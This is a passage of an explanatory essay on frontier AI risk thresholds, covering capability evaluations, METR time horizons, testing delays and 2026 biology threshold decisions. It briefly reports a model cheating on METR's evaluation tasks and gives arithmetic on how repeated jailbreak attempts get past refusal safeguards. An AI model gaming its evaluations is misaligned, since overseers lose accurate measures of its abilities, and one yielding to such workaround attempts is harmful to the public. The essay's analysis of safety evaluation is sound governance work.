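Anthropic partly guards against this. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If a comparison with competitors is a major part of a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report.

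### Starting from a risk threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a more explicit approach in 2024. A company would first set a risk threshold and use it to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. Koessler et al. consider risk estimates too unreliable for now to base these decisions on them directly, but they think risk thresholds should play a more direct part if the estimates improve.

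In the invented example, the limit of one extra attack in 100 years is a risk threshold, and the 1.5 per cent success rate is the capability threshold that follows from it. Testers would only need to compare each new model's success rate with 1.5 per cent. Outsiders could see how the company reached that figure and challenge any step.

A company that adopts this proposal should revisit its estimates of attackers and their obstacles even when its models haven't changed, because an error in the original estimate carries over into every later decision. If 200 groups a year were trying to carry out the attack instead of 20, a model at the 1.5 per cent threshold would add one attack every ten years, ten times the intended limit, even though its test results would be the same.

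*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) connects the acceptable level of risk to both capabilities and safeguards through pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator measures something dangerous, such as a model's performance on a test of weapons knowledge. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level high enough to keep the overall risk within the company's tolerance.

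The invented attack shows how such a pair could work. Without safeguards, a model that raises the technical success rate to 10 per cent adds 0.18 attacks a year. To stay within the limit of 0.01, the safeguards must stop a share of attackers equal to

1 − 0.01/0.18 ≈ 94 per cent

from getting the model's help. If a later model raised the success rate to 30 per cent, it would add 0.58 attacks a year, and the safeguards would have to stop about 98 per cent. This is the same kind of calculation as the one for the wall around the ammonia tank.

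The advantage over a single capability threshold is that the requirement keeps rising as models improve. But the company needs a believable figure for the share of attackers its safeguards stop, and that share can fall as attackers adapt. A safeguard that stops 94 per cent of attackers in January may stop far fewer in June if someone publishes a way around it.

Meta has published figures that look like half of such a pair. Its illustrative example would require a model above the moderate level to refuse, or answer safely, at least 80 per cent of the time on a test of dangerous biological questions, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. If a model only just met the 40 per cent minimum and each attempt were independent, an attacker who used such tricks five times would have about a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe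 answer (1 − 0.4⁵). One unsafe answer is far from a working weapon, and Meta also promises consistent refusals against the most advanced known tricks. But Meta doesn't show how 80 or 40 per cent would keep the chance of an attack below any particular limit.

### What assessors and the European Union expect

In December 2025, SaferAI, the non-profit behind Campos and colleagues' framework, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

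Almost none of the companies had stated a risk tolerance in numbers. The assessment gives some credit for a tolerance stated in words, more for one that attaches a probability to a described scenario, and full credit only for one that quantifies both severity and probability.

The scores partly reflect SaferAI's view of how companies should manage risk. A company that distrusts numerical estimates of AI risk could reasonably object to losing marks for leaving them out. The policies have also changed, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publishing new documents in 2026. But the central criticism still applies to the thresholds described here, because none sets a maximum yearly probability for a given harm.

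European law doesn't require a numerical estimate of risk. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each serious risk, but they can express the result as a number, a position in a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate".

Signatories must also set acceptance criteria, usually as risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, but they may also include estimates of risk. Signatories must add a safety margin for uncertainty, justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and hold back a model if the risk is too high. The Code therefore requires signatories to estimate likelihood but lets them decide what level is acceptable, and they can set the threshold by capability alone.

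To meet these requirements, OpenAI estimates severity and probability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, because it thinks monitoring models after release would work better than testing them beforehand. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out.

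The Code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks, Tier 3, is worded much like the Critical level that Astra met in September 2026, so OpenAI seems to need a fourth. To define it, OpenAI would have to decide what a model could do that is worse than breaking into many of the world's best-protected systems without human help.

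## Testing the threshold against slow and fast capability growth

A capability threshold applies whenever a model reaches it, whether that takes one year or twenty. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls such rules if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay releasing or developing it until certain safeguards are in place.

Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the example of a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it, or not store it at all.

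People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still accept such a rule. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect safeguards soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive loses little besides the cost of testing. But safeguards take time to build, so a developer still needs a forecast to know when to start. Karnofsky suggests that companies predict when their models will reach the threshold and staff their safety teams accordingly.

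### How early to start preparing

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, mostly on software tasks, measures their capability by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model would probably succeed at half the time. The model itself usually works for much less time than the expert.

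Suppose a company sets its capability threshold at a time horizon of 160 hours, or about four working weeks. Its models now manage 16 hours, and the safeguards will take 12 months to build. The time horizon has to double

log₂(160/16) ≈ 3.3 times

before it reaches the threshold. If each doubling takes d months, the company has 3.3 × d months left, and it must start preparing when its models manage 160/2^(12/d) hours.

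| Doubling time | Threshold reached in | Start preparing at | Start, if tests are 3 months apart | Start, if tests are 6 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23 months | 49 hours | 36 hours | 27 hours |
| 4 months | 13 months | 20 hours | 12 hours | 7 hours |
| 2 months | 7 months | 2.5 hours | 53 minutes | 19 minutes |

If the doubling time is seven months, the company can wait almost a year before it starts. If the doubling time is four months, it has about six weeks, and if it is two months, the company should have started more than five months ago.

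The last two columns allow for gaps between tests. A model that falls just short of the starting point in one test may exceed it the next day, and the company won't find out until the next test. With a doubling time of four months and tests every three months, the company should start at 12 hours, which its models have already exceeded.

Now suppose that a new training method takes the company's models from 16 hours to 160 between two tests. Even a company that planned for a doubling time of four months would have no safeguards ready. The if-then commitment would still work, but the company would have to hold the model back for a year. A company with no promise to pause, such as Anthropic since February 2026, would have to choose between that delay and going ahead with unfinished safeguards. The best protection against a jump is to build the slowest safeguards before any test result requires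 them, even though some of that work may be unnecessary.

### Which growth rate is closest

The four-month case is the closest to METR's measurements. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days (about 6.4 months) since 2019, 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) since 2024. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

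The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their current level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. With a doubling time of four months, an error that large would shift the date when horizons reach the 160-hour threshold by almost five months in either direction.

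The difference can be even larger for a single model. In June, METR (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if testers discarded the runs in which it cheated, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. At the four-month rate, the model would reach the invented threshold in 15 months by the first estimate and in less than five months by the second, and it has already passed it by the third. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and regarded any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had.

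Long tasks are hard to build and time. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report on its November results, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range after 2023, so the faster doubling times may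 partly reflect the choice of measure.

The timing also depends on whether the harm requires the kind of work that METR tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the 160-hour threshold referred to work like OpenAI's, closing the 33-fold gap would take about five more doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate.

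Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of ability at every job. In METR's November tests, models also designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. But a program can check whether an attack on a computer network has worked, so gains on automatically checked tasks may carry over to cyberattacks better than to running a laboratory.

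Even within software, extrapolating from hours to months is risky. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. A model with a time horizon of several months might therefore still be unable to do much of what a person does in that time.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The estimates for the two models imply a doubling time of two months, but the range for Opus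 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so they are weak evidence for such fast growth.

Forecasters also underestimated how well models would solve problems without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the same researchers had earlier forecast a time horizon for such problems of more than seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimate that GPT-6 Astra's is already between 15 and 40 minutes, though this figure is rough because the model solves so many of their tasks.

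Such misses were common. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September.

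Past errors don't prove that the next forecast will be too slow, but they matter because underestimating growth has different consequences from overestimating it. If the company in the example plans for a doubling time of seven months and it is actually four, the company starts work on safeguards at 49 hours and reaches the threshold about seven months later, with five months of work left. If it plans for four months and the doubling time is actually seven, it starts at 20 hours and finishes the safeguards nine months early. Early safeguards cost money and may need updating, but for a severe harm that is usually much better than having none ready.

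### How late the tests might be

Testers may also take a while to notice that an AI system has crossed a threshold. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this delay. The model ranks dangerous capabilities on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assumes that tests never raise false alarms. Testers estimate how dangerous a system is from the highest level that any test detects.

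The model gives tests a detection rate, r, which can differ along the scale. If r is constant, the threshold is at level T and the system's true level is y, the chance that tests have detected the crossing is

1 − e^(−r(y − T)).

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at level 5 and assume that AI systems gain one level per time step. With a detection rate of 2, testers notice that systems have crossed the threshold half a step late on average. With a rate of 0.5, they are about 1.5 steps late, and there is an 8 per cent chance that they still haven't noticed when systems reach level 10.

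The results are worse if nobody has built the harder tests. When the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker set of tests has a chance of missing the crossing of

e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 41 per cent.

The stronger set has only a 9 per cent chance, because it is likely to detect systems between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, even the stronger set misses it more than 80 per cent of the time.

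Testers who build only the hardest tests can't see systems approaching the threshold and may have nothing prepared when one crosses it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current level of AI and tests for greater dangers.

They also simulate competition that causes companies to cut spending on new tests. The early tests work well until AI systems outgrow them. The estimate becomes badly wrong just past the threshold, after people have had time to start trusting it.

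To convert these steps into months, suppose each step is one doubling of the time horizon. A delay of 1.5 steps would then last over ten months at the slowest of the three growth rates and three months at the fastest. At either rate, the AI system would be able to do tasks almost three times as long as the threshold by the time anyone noticed the crossing, but faster growth would leave less time to respond.

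Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that it is hard to work out the detection rate of a real set of tests. Their percentages are useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget, but a company can't use them to work out how likely its own tests are to miss something.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses METR's data to make the simulation more realistic. Time horizons double every seven months, and testers examine a new model every three months from 2025 to 2030. The threshold is 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours. The paper describes this as roughly two weeks, counting every hour of the day, but it is more than seven 40-hour work weeks.

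A full evaluation in the simulation includes tasks that the model completes anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent of the time. Bova found that a task that takes a person twice as long typically costs twice as much to run. When money runs short, the simulated testers drop the hardest tasks first.

The result depends on how testers score the model. One method adds up its success rates, giving more weight to harder tasks. With fewer hard tasks, this score falls, so testers notice late or never that the model has crossed the threshold. METR's method fits a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and uses it to estimate the time horizon. This method caused no such delay in the simulation, even after large budget cuts.

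Bova's recommendation to use METR's method more widely seems sensible, but the simulation favours the method because the simulated models' success rates follow the same kind of curve that the method fits. Real models might do well on the tasks that are practical to test and then improve faster or slower on longer ones. METR's doubts about readings above 16 hours show how hard it is to extend the curve beyond the tasks tested.

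Fast growth would also quickly raise the estimated cost of testing. If the cost of a task is proportional to its length, a full evaluation becomes about three times as expensive each year when task length doubles every seven months, eight times when it doubles every four months, and 64 times when it doubles every two. A company that kept its testing budget constant would soon be in the position of Bova's underfunded testers.

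### Test intervals and safety margins

Early company policies tied testing to computation as well as to the calendar. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. OpenAI's first framework, also in 2023, called for tests after every doubling of effective compute. Google's first framework, in 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training.

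Anthropic also set a safety margin, aiming to design tests that would trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous capability. The margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that a model couldn't pass one test and become dangerous before the next. Karnofsky describes the same idea as a buffer. Because most tests are easier than the real task, a developer can act when a model does well on them instead of waiting until it clearly has the dangerous capability.

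In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months. Its current policy allows the same maximum gap between Risk Reports. A longer interval gives testers more time to get the best performance out of a model, and a single METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. But doubling the interval squares the margin a company needs. If a model's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. If it doubles every two months, the factors are 2.8 and 8.

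A company with the 160-hour threshold and a six-month interval would therefore have to apply its safeguards at 57 hours in the first case and at 20 hours in the second. If it sets its intervals only by the calendar, it has to widen its margin whenever progress speeds up. Intervals based on effective compute get shorter as progress speeds up, because the company reaches each fourfold increase sooner.

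### A threshold for the speed of progress

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how fast capabilities grow. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating that research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

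Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the growth over a year. If effective compute used to increase ninefold each year, it would now increase 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic's original sixfold safety margin would last almost ten months at the old rate and less than five at the new one.

This threshold matters for all the others because a lead-time calculation assumes a constant doubling time. If AI halves the doubling time from four months to two, the company in the example has to start preparing at 2.5 hours instead of 20. A plan that was on schedule can then be months late, even though no model has crossed another threshold.

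Anthropic may already have reached the threshold. In early November 2026, the company said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

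Outsiders can't fully check this. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, argues that the published data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Under that reading, whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends on whether the jump counts as part of the trend.

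Cotra calculates that for the overall rate of progress to double, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, the required speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to around ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

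Cotra acknowledges that the factor of ten is very uncertain, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. But if the factor is even roughly right, a company that waits for overall progress to double before responding will already have seen a much larger change in its own research.

### Comparing with a moving baseline

Anthropic compares its rate of progress with a fixed period in the past. If it compared each year with the year before, progress that doubled in speed and stayed there would cross the threshold in the first year but not the second, even though AI would still be improving twice as fast as before the speedup.

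The same problem affects thresholds for weapons. Suppose that novices using the tools of 2021 succeed at a difficult technical step 1 per cent of the time, and each new AI model multiplies that rate by 1.3. No single increase looks dramatic, but after nine releases the rate is above 10 per cent. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 would show the whole increase, and Anthropic's comparison with the best models of 2023 would show most of it. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor might never find a significant change.

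Fixed baselines get harder to use as they age. In Karnofsky's ideal experiment, the control group can use search engines and textbooks but not the AI model. By 2026 many search engines provide answers written by AI. Testers can block those websites, but participants may also have learned laboratory techniques from a chatbot years earlier, which testers can't undo.

A fixed baseline can also stop distinguishing between models. If every leading model helps far more than the tools of 2021, all of them exceed the threshold, and the comparison doesn't show whether a new one makes attacks any more likely. Testers have to compare the new model with the tools people have now to find out. A developer can use the fixed baseline to decide when safeguards are necessary and a current baseline to estimate what a particular release would add.

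Cheaper laboratory equipment could also make an old model's advice more dangerous, much as new houses downstream can put an unchanged dam in a higher hazard class.

### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This would turn if-then commitments into a series of industry-wide steps. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

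Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. For probabilities that vary from word to word,

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. Developers can calculate this cheaply throughout training, without waiting for people to spend weeks on comparison tasks, so they could see a limit approaching.

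Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

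That last objection is particularly serious for a safety threshold. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing a cyberattack without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep increasing a dangerous ability while its model's measured perplexity stayed the same. Companies could still use perplexity as an early warning, but they would also need to test directly for the abilities that could cause the harm.

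## Judging whether a model has crossed the threshold

A test for a dangerous ability can miss a model that has the ability or flag one that doesn't. Few tests avoid both mistakes, so a test that can show that a model hasn't crossed the threshold often can't show that a model has.

A written virology exam, for example, is useful mainly for ruling models out. A model that fails it almost certainly can't talk a novice through making a virus, but passing doesn't show that a model can, since it might only be good at exams.

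### What a test result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. It runs a quick test that flags 95 per cent of dangerous models and 40 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100 models like this one, 20 would be dangerous and 80 safe. The test would flag 19 of the dangerous ones and 32 of the safe ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

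19 / (19 + 32) ≈ 37 per cent.

The test would clear one dangerous model and 48 safe ones, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

1 / (1 + 48) ≈ 2 per cent.

The negative result comes close to settling the question. After the positive one, the model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous.

A second quick test might not help much, because a safe model that does well on one virology exam will probably do well on another. If the tests' errors were independent, two flags would raise the chance that the model is dangerous to 59 per cent. The developer needs a test that rarely flags safe models, such as an exercise in which people use the model to complete a realistic project. Suppose this exercise flags only 30 per cent of dangerous models, because people make mistakes even with good advice, but just 1 per cent of safe ones. A flagged model then has an 88 per cent chance of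 being dangerous. An unflagged one still has a 15 per cent chance, so the exercise can't replace the quick test.

OpenAI accepts this limit in its Frontier Governance Framework. Before releasing a model, it runs automated tests and sets the important scores in advance. It holds that some of these tests can help rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has. It also considers outside evaluations and experts' attempts to misuse the model, and then makes what it calls a holistic judgment.

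Testers may not get the best performance from a model, which also makes it harder to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI treats the performance seen in one round of testing as a lower bound, because users may later find better prompts and tools. If poor prompting meant that the quick test caught only 60 per cent of dangerous models, a model it cleared would have a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous instead of 2 per cent.

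### Who has to prove what

A 37 per cent chance that a model has crossed the threshold is too high to rule out a crossing and too low to establish one. The developer therefore has to apply safeguards if the rule requires them unless the developer can rule out a crossing, but not if the rule requires someone to establish the crossing first.

The better rule depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Effective safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the harm a dangerous model would do without them, exceeds the burden they impose. If that chance is 37 per cent, the harm has to be at least 2.7 times the burden, and if it is 2 per cent, at least 49 times. If the harm would be thousands of deaths, a filter on biology questions is easily justified at either probability, but halting a whole company's work is less obviously justified.

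With a capability threshold, a developer doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is, but it does have to estimate the chance that its model has crossed the threshold and decide how high a chance is acceptable.

Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had released all its earlier models under the second of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-2. Its policy required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not shown to be far enough below one. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, so the company could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company applied the safeguards without having determined that the model required them, and might remove them if further tests showed that it did not.

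The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security measures to stop thieves from copying the model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a file as large as a model would take a long time to steal. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described the standard of proof in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company did not know that the model was risky, but "it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

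There was little evidence at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one Anthropic trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, with or without access to a Claude model that had no safeguards. With groups this small, one or two unusually able participants could change the result. The institute listed no such trial for any of the six other developers it assessed.

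OpenAI followed the same rule when it paused some of its work on Astra before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical level.

Precaution about the threshold is useful only if the safeguards are switched on. Anthropic chose caution when it was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the new classifiers did not cover conversations with the company's contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 until April 2026.

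### The zone of ambiguity

Quick tests get less useful as models improve. If every new model passes, whether or not it is safe, a pass gives the developer no reason to change its original estimate of 20 per cent.

By February 2026 this had largely happened in biology. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low, but passing these tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had expected the thresholds to be much clearer.

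When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it could apply the safeguards anyway. The doubt did more damage to its efforts to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped to show governments and competitors evidence that a model had crossed an important threshold and persuade them to act too, but "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for asking other companies to spend money.

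### A trial with 153 novices

Better evidence has to come from people doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind published by then. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

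The researchers randomly chose 77 participants to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the rest of the internet. Everyone attempted the same tasks, which together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

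Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had a somewhat higher success rate at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent) and finished that task about six days sooner on average. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

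This result is only weakly reassuring, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer might consider such a doubling dangerous and initially put the probability that the model causes it at 20 per cent. Assuming a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the negative result would lower that probability only to about 14 per cent.

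To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that the success rate on the core tasks was about 1.3 times as high with AI, with a 95 per cent range from 0.7 to 2.4 times. In the invented attack, novices without AI succeed at the technical work 1 per cent of the time, so with AI they would succeed between 0.7 and 2.4 per cent of the time. A society that had set its capability threshold at 1.5 per cent couldn't tell from this trial whether the AI models had crossed it, but if it had set the threshold at 6 per cent, it could be fairly confident that they hadn't.

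That confidence would apply only to novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer biology models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI. On the other hand, the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which real attackers would have to obtain themselves.

The participants started work on 26 June 2025, and the results came out almost eight months later, on 18 February 2026. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's measurements roughly suggest for software tasks, they grew almost fourfold between those dates. Developers now release successive models in less time than that. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 only 69 days later. The laboratory sessions in this trial took 58 days, not counting recruitment, grading or analysis.

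The delay weakens negative results more than positive ones. A finding that an old model is dangerous stays useful because its successors are probably dangerous too, but a finding that an old model is safe is little evidence about the model the developer is about to release.

### The biology decisions of 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as having crossed CB-1, its lower biology threshold, which concerns known weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, but *Claude Fable 5*, the company's safety report on the model, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

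Anthropic had recently reworded CB-2, calling the change a clarification. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, ConductAtlas' record of the policy change, the older wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries that the threshold now leaves out every other route to a new weapon. The change may also have mattered in June, because significant help for well-resourced attackers sounds close to what the older wording described.

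Anthropic made the same decision about Mythos 5.1 in September. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the decision but finds the evidence narrow. It notes that the decision rested largely on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check. It also questions a test of designing RNA sequences. Human competitors had two to three hours, worth at least $300 at the wages the reviewers assume, while the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth $50. The model might have scored higher with a larger budget, so the test may have understated its ability.

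Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats it as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. The company found that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold.

In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 as well. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from exercises in which teams had up to 16 hours to work on research problems with the model. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team had yet produced a plan that graders rated above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misidentified minor variations on existing work as new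 ideas.

Mowshowitz agrees that this model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but he objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have counted as crossing it. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, which will suddenly make them more capable, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

That doubt seems justified. Comparing each model with the last one works as long as new models keep failing in the same ways. Between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, the estimated time saved almost doubled while feasibility stayed low, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the increase in time saved or the low feasibility would have counted for more.

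*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, identifies a bias in how developers reach such decisions. A company can conclude that a model hasn't crossed CB-2 by finding just one missing step, but to conclude that it has, the company needs evidence covering nearly the whole process of making a weapon, which it can't ethically test. The post proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding warning levels below them, based on things a company can measure, such as how much time a model saves or how often an expert has to correct it.

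If Anthropic had announced in advance that it would add safeguards once a model saved teams ten working days, Mythos 5.2 would have triggered them and Opus 5.5 would not. Nobody would have had to argue about whether either model could replace a specialist. Someone would still have to choose the number of days, and a poor choice could trigger safeguards too early. But a company can attach milder measures to a warning level, so a mistake would do less harm.

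Anthropic already protects its models more heavily than these decisions require. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. These protections limit the damage if the company is wrong about CB-2, but they also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology.

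### What happens to promises near the threshold

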